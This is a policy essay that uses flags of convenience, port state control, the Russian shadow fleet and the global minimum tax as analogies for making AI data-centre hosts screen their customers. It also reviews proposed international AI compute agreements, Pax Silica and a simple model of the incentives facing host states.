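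In January 2026 the countries behind the global minimum tax agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the extra tax that other states collect on low-taxed profits abroad. The United States had threatened retaliatory taxes the year before. It keeps its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits, at a somewhat lower rate and calculated on the total instead of country by country. A haven can still charge American groups a 15 per cent tax of its own, but it has less reason to, because other states can no longer collect the money if it doesn't.

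The November chip rule applies the principle of the minimum tax to customer screening. If a host state doesn't require data centres to check their customers, the chip supplier must find out how the data centres check them before it can ship. The host then gains little by having no screening law. But it also gains less by adopting one than a tax haven would by adopting the minimum tax, since screening brings in no revenue. The main benefit of a law would be that the host's own officials, and not only a foreign supplier, would know who was using the machines.

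Timing matters more for screening than for tax. A home state can collect unpaid tax a year late and lose only the interest. If it learns a year later that a restricted customer trained a model in a data centre that doesn't screen customers, it can punish the provider, but the customer already has the model.

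## What flags of convenience show about states that stay out

For about a century, shipowners have been able to choose which country's rules apply to their ships. Many choose a flag of convenience, the flag of a state they have no real link to, because it costs less or brings lighter rules. Standards on these ships still rose from the 1980s onward, mainly because ports, insurers and other outsiders insisted on it. Similar pressure has worked less well since 2022 on the tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil.

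### How a ship gets its nationality

No country owns the high seas, so the law of the sea gives every ship the nationality of the state that registers it, called the flag state. On the high seas, other states may board the ship only in a few situations, such as suspected piracy. In return, the flag state must inspect the ship, set its safety rules and certify its crew. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define one. A state can therefore open its register to foreign owners, an arrangement known as an open registry.

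American owners were among the first to use flags of convenience. In 1922 two American passenger liners moved to Panama's flag so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Lower wages were a more lasting attraction, since an owner under Panama's flag could hire sailors of any nationality. Liberia opened its register in 1948 with help from Edward Stettinius, a former American secretary of state. Private companies in Virginia now run the registers of Liberia and the Marshall Islands for the two governments.

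A registry usually charges a fee when a ship joins and a yearly tax based on the ship's size, regardless of its profit. About 5,400 ships fly the Liberian flag, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping institute ISL. If each paid $10,000 a year (an invented figure), the registry would take in $54 million. It would have to pay for offices and inspectors, but Liberia wouldn't need its own shipyards or shipowners.

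The table gives the carrying capacity of the three largest registers in millions of deadweight tons (the weight a ship can carry). The 2026 figures come from *Maritime and other transport* (2026) and the 2023 figures from *Merchant fleet*, both by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body.

| Register | Start of 2023 | Start of 2026 | Share of world fleet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 378 | 447 | 18% |
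| Panama | 365 | 350 | 14% |
| Marshall Islands | 299 | 318 | 13% |

The largest owners are Greek, Chinese and Japanese. At the start of 2023, 87 per cent of Greek-owned capacity and 84 per cent of Japanese-owned capacity sailed under foreign flags.

### How ports took over the inspections

In March 1978 the tanker Amoco Cadiz, which flew Liberia's flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. France suffered the damage from a ship that Liberia was supposed to supervise. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Authorities in Asia and the Pacific signed a similar agreement in Tokyo in 1993. Seven other regions have similar agreements, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspections.

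Port state control works because a ship in port is on the port state's territory, so inspectors can board it without asking the flag state. They check the ship's certificates first and look more closely if something seems wrong. If they find serious defects, they can detain the ship until the owner repairs them. Inspectors worldwide carried out more than 77,400 inspections of about 32,470 ships in 2025, according to *The Inspection Iceberg* by RightShip, a company that sells ship-safety checks. They detained the ship 3.6 per cent of the time, for an average of 5.6 days. An owner who earns $30,000 a day from a ship would lose about $170,000 in that time and would also have to pay for the repairs.

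The Paris authorities also rate the flags. They have long sorted flags into white, grey and black lists using the detentions of the past three years. Their method treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as acceptable and allows for chance. With N inspections, a flag goes on the black list if its ships have had more detentions than

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

It goes on the white list if it has had fewer than

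0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

A flag with 1,000 inspections goes on the black list if 84 or more of them end in detention, and on the white list if 56 or fewer do. Inspectors visit ships from badly rated flags more often, and the Paris members can ban such a ship from all their ports after repeated detentions.

The lists give a registry a commercial reason to improve. The owner of a sound ship loses time to extra inspections if other ships under the same flag are unsafe. The owner can avoid this by moving to a better flag, and the registry then loses that owner's fees. In Simmons's terms, high standards became good business for registries, as capital requirements did for banks.

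A flag state also gains little by staying out of the main shipping treaties. The treaties on safety, pollution and seafarers' working conditions require members to give non-members' ships "no more favourable treatment" in port than members' ships. Under the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, for example, inspectors accept a certificate carried by members' ships as evidence of decent working conditions. Non-members' ships have no such certificate, so inspectors are likely to examine them more thoroughly.

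Private companies add their own requirements. Classification societies survey a ship's hull and machinery, and many flag states let them issue the official safety certificates too. Insurers usually refuse to cover a ship that no recognised society has approved, and banks want insurance before they lend against it. Many ports turn away tankers without proof of insurance for oil spills. An owner who changes flag may therefore still face the same surveyors and insurers. But the owner pays the classification society, which gives the society a reason to be lenient. A data-centre company that checks the ownership of its customers has the same conflict of interest.

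### Do inspections make ships safer?

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. Using Poisson models, a standard statistical method for counts, they found that a ship's age, type and flag all helped to predict its number of defects. They also compared successive inspections of the same ship in 874 cases. Inspectors reported 63 per cent fewer defects, on average, at the later inspection.

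Some of that fall may have other causes. If inspectors visited a ship when it was in unusually bad condition, it would probably have looked better the next time anyway. Owners who didn't want to make repairs could also have kept their ships away from Sweden, which would have removed the worst ships from the comparison. The study had no group of similar, uninspected ships, so the true effect could be well below 63 per cent. In *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010) credit port inspections with a major role in the decline of shipping accidents, but say that inspections can't prevent every hazard.

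Standards can also slip again. Ship detentions rose by about 70 per cent in five years while the number of inspections stayed flat, according to The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*. The figures come from Survitec, which sells safety equipment. Inspectors may have become stricter, but the world's ships are also getting older.

### Why registries moved to the middle

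DeSombre (2006) argues in *Flagging Standards* that registries compete by offering lax rules, but that this did not drive standards to the bottom because outsiders can cancel out the advantage. They do this by acting together to exclude low-standard ships from the benefits of the global market. She calls the result a "race to the middle". Open registries raise their standards far enough for their ships to avoid exclusion, but above that level they still compete on cost, which pulls the stricter countries down. Norway, for example, opened a second register in 1987 that let its shipowners hire foreign crews at foreign wages.

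Besides port inspections, DeSombre examines two other ways of excluding ships, union action and trade restrictions. The International Transport Workers' Federation, an alliance of unions, negotiates pay agreements for ships under flags of convenience, and dockworkers in some ports refuse to unload ships that lack an agreement. The trade restrictions concern fish. In the late 1990s the members of the Atlantic tuna commission agreed to stop importing bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, because boats under those flags ignored the commission's catch limits. Panama joined the commission in 1998, and the members then lifted the ban on its fish.

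The largest open registries now advertise their good records. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, rates flags on 19 criteria, including port inspections and treaty membership. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama each have at most one negative mark in the latest table. Shipowners have an interest in defending the flags they use, but the port inspection records come from government inspectors. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) attributes the growth of the leading registers partly to their compliance and place on the white lists.

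If computing power followed this pattern, most host states would end up with some customer screening, though less than the strictest states want. That may be enough to catch careless customers. But a determined developer could take a dangerous training run to the host with the weakest screening that would still accept it, so detecting the run depends more on that host's screening than on the average.

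### The tankers that left the system

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. Russia turned to a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with hidden owners and no insurance from the main Western insurers. The fleet had about 200 ships before the price cap, according to the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026), and a shipbroker counted 1,140 shadow oil tankers in August 2025, over 18 per cent of the world total. Estimates differ because there is no official definition.

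Shadow tankers at first mostly used open registries. Some small registries, including those of Eswatini, Gabon and Guinea-Bissau, grew quickly by taking them, according to TradeWinds. Western governments then pressured the registries. Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow tanker, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds after May 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026).

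The expelled tankers kept sailing. *Your Papers, Please* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that one of them, now called the Phoenix, has had nine names and flown the flags of Hong Kong, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, St Kitts and Nevis, Mongolia, Gabon, Djibouti and Russia. It also flew the flag of Benin, which had never registered it. Many others claimed flags they had no right to. *Europe Targets Shadow Fleet Tankers Falsely Flying Cameroon Flag, Sources Say* (Irish and Saul, 2026) reports that European countries began boarding tankers that falsely used Cameroon's flag.

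A false flag is risky for a ship's owner because it leaves the ship without a nationality, and the law of the sea lets any country's warships board a ship they suspect of having none. European authorities boarded and detained 13 tankers in the first half of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*. The number of shadow ships under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026.

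Part of that fall came from ships moving to Russia's own flag. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), counts 107 ships that joined the Russian register between January 2025 and June 2026. About 60 of them had flown a false flag after coming under sanctions. European navies have much less right to board the ships now that they fly the Russian flag, and Russian warships have escorted some through the English Channel.

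Russia may not want the whole fleet on its register. Only three ships joined in June, down from 25 in December. The Maritime Executive attributes the slowdown mainly to a draft decree that would cap the age of ships the register accepts. RUSI, a British defence institute, suspects in *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* (2026) that Russia is reluctant to take on the liabilities. Russia has already neglected one of these liabilities. The gas carrier Arctic Metagaz, which had joined the Russian register, exploded in March 2026 and drifted in the Mediterranean for more than a month. According to Babel's *Study* (2026), Russia made no attempt to salvage it and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with it.

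Pressure on registries and false flags has made the shadow tanker trade harder but has not stopped it. Shadow tankers still carry nearly 70 per cent of the crude oil Russia exports by sea, and RUSI puts the income at about $85 billion a year. Port inspections improved ordinary shipping because most owners need access to well-run ports, but a tanker that loads in Russia and unloads in India or China can avoid European ports.

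### Which part of a data centre has a flag

A data centre has no flag because it never leaves its host state's territory. The host state has the powers that a flag state and a port state share over a ship, so if it chooses not to screen customers, no foreign inspector will check the data centre as one might check a ship in port.

The companies involved can change their country of registration, much as shipowners can change a ship's flag. Suppose a Singapore company owns chips in Johor and rents them to a reseller in Hong Kong, whose customer is a company in the Cayman Islands. Any of the three could transfer its business to a new company in another country within weeks, without moving the chips.

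Companies are also harder to follow than ships. A large ship has an identification number from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency. It keeps that number for life, so investigators could trace the Phoenix through all its names. A new company gets a new registration number, and the only link to its predecessor may be a shared director or bank account. Chips have serial numbers, but these don't show who is renting them.

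Governments can respond by basing their rules on who owns a ship rather than where it is registered. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the United States introduced port fees in 2025 for ships with Chinese owners or operators and for many ships built in China, whatever flag they flew. It suspended the fees within weeks as part of a trade truce with China. The chip rule of November 2026 uses a similar test, based on the nationality of a customer's ultimate parent. UNCTAD expected shipping companies to avoid the port fees by moving their China-linked ships to routes that bypassed American ports. Restricted customers could likewise move to data centres that don't need American chips, if any are available.

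Data centres in orbit would be more like ships than those on land are. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and lawyers have long asked whether satellites could have flags of convenience too. Satellite owners have fewer states to choose from than shipowners, because the registering state must have launched the satellite, paid for the launch, or provided the territory or launch site. Regulators' best chance to inspect the chips would be before launch. Afterwards, an orbital data centre would still need radio frequencies and usually ground stations, and the countries that license these could demand customer checks.

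### What could play the port's part

A checkpoint can work like a port only if it controls something that data centres or their customers need repeatedly and can't easily get elsewhere. Chips are the hardest to get elsewhere at present, but data centres don't need new supplies often. Ships that were inspected in 2025 had an average of 2.4 inspections each. At that rate, a ship would have about 12 inspections in five years, while a data centre that replaced all its servers every five years might need only one large delivery. A growing data centre would have to go back to its supplier sooner, though, and any data centre needs spare parts.

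Software could make the checks more frequent. Chip suppliers could withhold updates and technical help from data centres that didn't screen their customers. But installed software would keep working, so a restricted customer could manage without updates for a long time. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the supplier renews a digital licence every few months. That would be closer to a port call, though chip buyers would have to trust the supplier not to use the licence for other purposes, and the United States not to use it as a political weapon.

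Banks and insurers have the most influence while a data centre still needs their money. The banks that paused loans to projects with Chinese tenants in November 2026 acted much like insurers that refuse to cover an unsafe ship. An owner that has repaid its loans, or gets its money from a friendly government, can ignore banks and insurers. Russia similarly let tankers do without other insurers by offering its own insurance.

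The closest equivalent to the tuna ban would be for a large market such as the European Union to refuse a model unless its developer showed that it had trained the model in a data centre that screens its customers. The rule would apply whichever state hosted the data centre, and for most AI companies access to European customers far outweighs the trouble of filing ownership papers. Enforcement would depend on records, because inspectors can't examine a finished model for its place of training as they can examine a ship for rust. A ban on sales would have little effect if the developer kept the model for its own use, gave it to an army or published it for anyone to download.

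These checkpoints work better the less the excluded customer can get elsewhere. Russia provided the tanker owners with flags, insurance and naval escorts, and buyers in Asia took the oil. Chinese AI companies have state banks and a large home market, so pressure through finance or foreign sales would hurt them less than a shortage of chips. A private developer that hides a dangerous project from every government is more vulnerable because it has no state to replace what suppliers, banks and foreign markets withhold. But these checkpoints can only stop a developer that somebody has identified, and suppliers and banks now look mainly for Chinese connections.

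## What proposed agreements would do about states outside them

An agreement between governments could require chip suppliers and banks to check for dangerous projects as well as Chinese connections, but it would have to deal with states that refused to join. Three proposals published between 2023 and 2025 describe ways to deal with those states.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as the Financial Action Task Force assesses their safeguards against money laundering. The founding states would agree on minimum standards, and the organisation would check whether each country's laws met them and whether its government enforced those laws. Compute providers would have to screen customers only if the founding states made screening one of the standards.

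Under the plan summarised in Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, certified countries would have to ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. The founders could also require certified countries to stop exporting AI chips to uncertified ones. States outside the agreement would therefore lose customers and perhaps access to chips, while members would continue to trade with each other. The summary suggests that a few major players could start the plan, because their trade policies would give other states a reason to join.

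A government that passed a screening law and then ignored it could lose its certificate. The loss would hurt every AI company in the country, including the careful ones, giving them all a reason to press for enforcement. But assessors who study laws and agencies could easily miss a single secret training run.

The import ban would be hard to apply. Suppose a British company trains a model in an uncertified country, and a German factory uses the model to design a pump. Officials would have to decide whether the model counts as British, and customs officers could not tell from the pump that the factory had used the model.

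### Sharing benefits with members

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement loosely modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. They would monitor large compute providers to identify customers that might be developing such systems. This is close to customer screening, but it would not affect most customers.

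Poorer members could choose from benefits such as subsidised access to finished models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, and cash. Outsiders would face export controls on chips, large amounts of cloud computing, and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of high-risk models. A company in an outside state could then neither buy advanced chips nor rent many of them from a member.

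O'Keefe proposes catching members that break the rules through inspections by a central organisation, reviews by other members, and the intelligence and police work of the most powerful states. A government that failed these checks would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software.

He also worries that a state might collect the benefits and then leave. Members could end subsidised access to a model within hours, but they could not easily recover chips or copied weights. The safest benefits to give are therefore those that keep the recipient dependent on the giver.

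### Inspecting what the chips do

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further. They want to halt progress towards AI that could destroy humanity. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Members would have 120 days to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, in a declared site open to inspectors. By comparison, the November 2026 rule allows restricted customers about 750 H100s, which could reach 10^24 operations in about 16 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

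Inspectors would check what the chips were doing instead of who was renting them. Data-centre operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some or measure power use and network traffic. A shell company would do little for a developer, because the ban would apply to everyone. However, operators would have to accept far more intrusion than a check of ownership papers.

The main benefit of membership would be permission to own AI chips in large numbers. By default, the treaty would allow chip sales between members and bar sales to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would be watching, although Scher and colleagues say members could ban that too. The November rule tries to close the renting loophole, but under this treaty renting to outsiders would be safer than letting them own chips.

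A dishonest member would have to hide its chips from satellites, whistleblowers and inspectors who could demand access to a suspected site. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, so a member could probably hide several times the 16 H100s it is permitted. A state might also join, build up a chip industry and then leave. To prevent this, the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chip-making equipment, even between members.

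Members would use diplomatic pressure and sanctions against outside states that worked towards superintelligence, and could go on to disrupt the work by other means. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

Small hosts could also become more important over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, a model that needs 48,000 H100s today would need about 1,800 in three years. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

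Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate signing any treaty. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear safeguards arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the nuclear treaty. A state or territory can therefore follow an agreement's rules without joining it.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, is much looser than any of these proposals. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. By June 2026 the initiative included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

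That month, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration favouring growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The National reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full text. The signatories agree that they should together protect technologies that would help "hostile actors" if stolen or illicitly transferred, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They also repeat an earlier commitment to cooperate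 in enforcing "our respective policies", so each country keeps its own rules, and a country without a screening law has no screening rules to enforce.

The declaration does not require signatories to screen customers, and it provides for no inspections and no penalty for a signatory that does nothing. The signatories plan working groups, and five have been proposed. The one on AI security and resilience could take up screening if its members wished.

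Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and Saudi Arabia did not sign the agreement. None of them is on The National's June list of Pax Silica members either, though that list has a few countries fewer than Bean's count. Argentina belongs to Pax Silica but was not among the ten signatories. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

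Signing has not guaranteed a country's chip supply. Singapore signed, but suppliers still need a licence to send advanced chips to most companies there.

### Four tools tried on one host

Governments could use four tools to influence a host: making chip supplies conditional on screening, imposing duties on providers through their home states, closing markets, and paying the host or giving it technical help. The first host in the break-even model earns 60 a year from ordinary customers and 40 from the haven trade, and would spend 1 a year on screening. It gets 59 if it joins a screening agreement, and 100 if it stays out and nobody reacts. The table shows what each choice is worth to the host under different tools, and the strengths of those tools are invented.

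| Tool | Staying out | Joining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 59 |
| A 50% chance of losing all its chips | 50 | 59 |
| Home-state duties that end three-quarters of the haven trade | 70 | 59 |
| Closed markets that drive away half the ordinary customers | 70 | 59 |
| A payment of 20 a year for joining | 100 | 79 |
| Home-state duties and closed markets together | 40 | 59 |

Conditional chip supply is the only tool in the table that changes the host's choice by itself, but its effect depends on the host having no other source of chips. If Chinese chips could save 60 per cent of the host's business, then even if the host were certain to be cut off, it would keep 60, slightly more than it would get by joining.

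Withholding chips also has drawbacks for the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that too much control would shut American technology companies out of major markets, while too little would allow large-scale smuggling to China to continue. It recommends sorting countries into tiers and using chips as leverage in deals with undecided states. The United States can tailor such deals to each host, but they give every host a reason to hold out for better terms than its neighbour received.

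Duties that follow providers from their home state reduce the harm even if the host never joins. In the example, they remove 30 of the 40 in haven trade. The host still gains 11 by staying out, because local and Chinese providers can keep serving restricted customers. If those providers expanded enough to take over the lost business, the duties would achieve nothing.

Closing member countries' markets would affect the wrong customers, because developers that sell there would leave the host while a Chinese company that serves only China could stay. To make the host join, the ban would have to take away more than 41 of the 60 that ordinary customers bring in, and a few small members could hardly cause a loss that large.

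Delay could make a ban counterproductive. If half the ordinary customers had left permanently before the host joined, joining would be worth only 29. Staying out with a 50 per cent chance of losing all its chips would be worth 35 on average, so a threat that would have worked before the ban would now fail.

Payment alone would have to reach 41 a year. Technical help covering the full cost of screening would be worth only 1, so it could change the decision only of a state with almost no haven trade. But if home-state duties had cut the haven trade to 10, a payment of 11 would be enough. Members might also have to pay hosts that would have screened anyway, since otherwise every host would have a reason to threaten to leave.

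The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends investment funds and better access to AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. These could satisfy a government that mainly wants to use AI, but would be poor compensation for one that wants rent and construction work from data centres.

In the example, neither home-state duties nor closed markets are enough on their own to make the host join, but together they are. The duties remove most of the haven trade and the market ban removes half the ordinary business, so the host is better off joining even if no one threatens its chip supply.

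### If China or the United States stays out

These tools work on a small host because other countries control things it needs. China relies less on other countries because it makes its own AI chips, though not yet enough, has plenty of power and a large home market, and is the home state of its own cloud companies. If other countries could take away only 30 of the example's 100, even a penalty that was sure to be imposed would leave the outsider with 70, compared with 59 for joining. A ban on goods made with Chinese AI would also be expensive for the members, who would have to check or refuse many of their imports.

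China's absence would leave a very large gap in a scheme meant to detect dangerous training runs, but it would not matter to one meant to deny computing power to Chinese companies, since China would never agree to refuse its own companies.

Conditions on chip sales can't fill that gap. An American rule of January 2026 requires exporters that want easier licensing to identify their customers' remote users in certain countries of concern, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Companies with licences to sell to China must also document who ends up using the chips and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). But the paper describes these conditions as very difficult to verify, because buyers can move chips after import, shell companies can hide the users, and civilian and military work overlap.

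If the United States stayed out, the other members would lose most of their leverage, because it controls the chips, the largest cloud companies and a huge market. Its allies would still have some. O'Keefe notes that only the Dutch company ASML can make the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also supply essential parts of the chip supply chain. But allied governments would hurt their own companies by using that leverage against Washington, and they also rely on American military support. They could instead refuse AI services from American developers that did not report large training runs, but their own businesses would then lose some of the best models.

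A large state is more likely to accept checks if its rival accepts them too. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would form the initial governing council, each with a veto, and would send inspectors to approve the larger permitted training runs. The veto might persuade both to join, but it would weaken enforcement. The council would approve inspections of suspected sites by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services to detect cheating by the other.

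Talks between the two governments have been much more modest. Before the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary said they would discuss how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA. An emergency channel they had discussed in September was not yet working. Such a channel helps only if a government knows about a dangerous project on its territory, and without customer screening it may not know.

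### Would such a club entrench the powerful?

Critics can object that the countries with the chips would write the rules and everyone else would have to obey them or lose access. Under the certification plan, the founders would choose the standards before most states had joined. The draft treaty gives vetoes to the two strongest AI powers. Many countries that host data centres have no leading AI developer, so they would pay to control risks created by other countries' companies.

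China's foreign ministry made a related complaint about the San Francisco Declaration, saying countries should not be "forming exclusive groupings" over AI (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Bean defends Pax Silica but notes that critics find it too centred on the United States.

O'Keefe argues that poorer members should lead in defining the benefits they receive, and that formal procedures could restrain the strongest members. He concedes that many people in the Global South think similar promises in nuclear agreements fell short. Scher and colleagues argue that an unrestrained race would concentrate power far more than an agreement would, possibly leaving one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

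The objection is stronger against agreements meant to deny computing power to Chinese companies, because a host country like Malaysia gains much less from denying those companies access than from catching a developer whose model could help cause a pandemic.

Hosts also have reason to doubt promises of shared benefits. The National reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the American developer Anthropic to disable its latest models for all foreign nationals. A host that had given up its haven trade in return for access to those models would have lost its compensation immediately, even if it was a partner of the United States. Cash or chips already delivered would be safer for the host, but it could keep them after breaking the agreement.

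Powerful states could answer the objection better by accepting the same checks. Trager and colleagues would exempt AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Scher and colleagues would cover military data centres too, with less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, and admit that this might seem unfair. Heim and colleagues wanted American rules to cover domestic customers as well. A Malaysian minister could defend a screening law more easily if a company renting the same number of chips in Virginia had to file the same papers.
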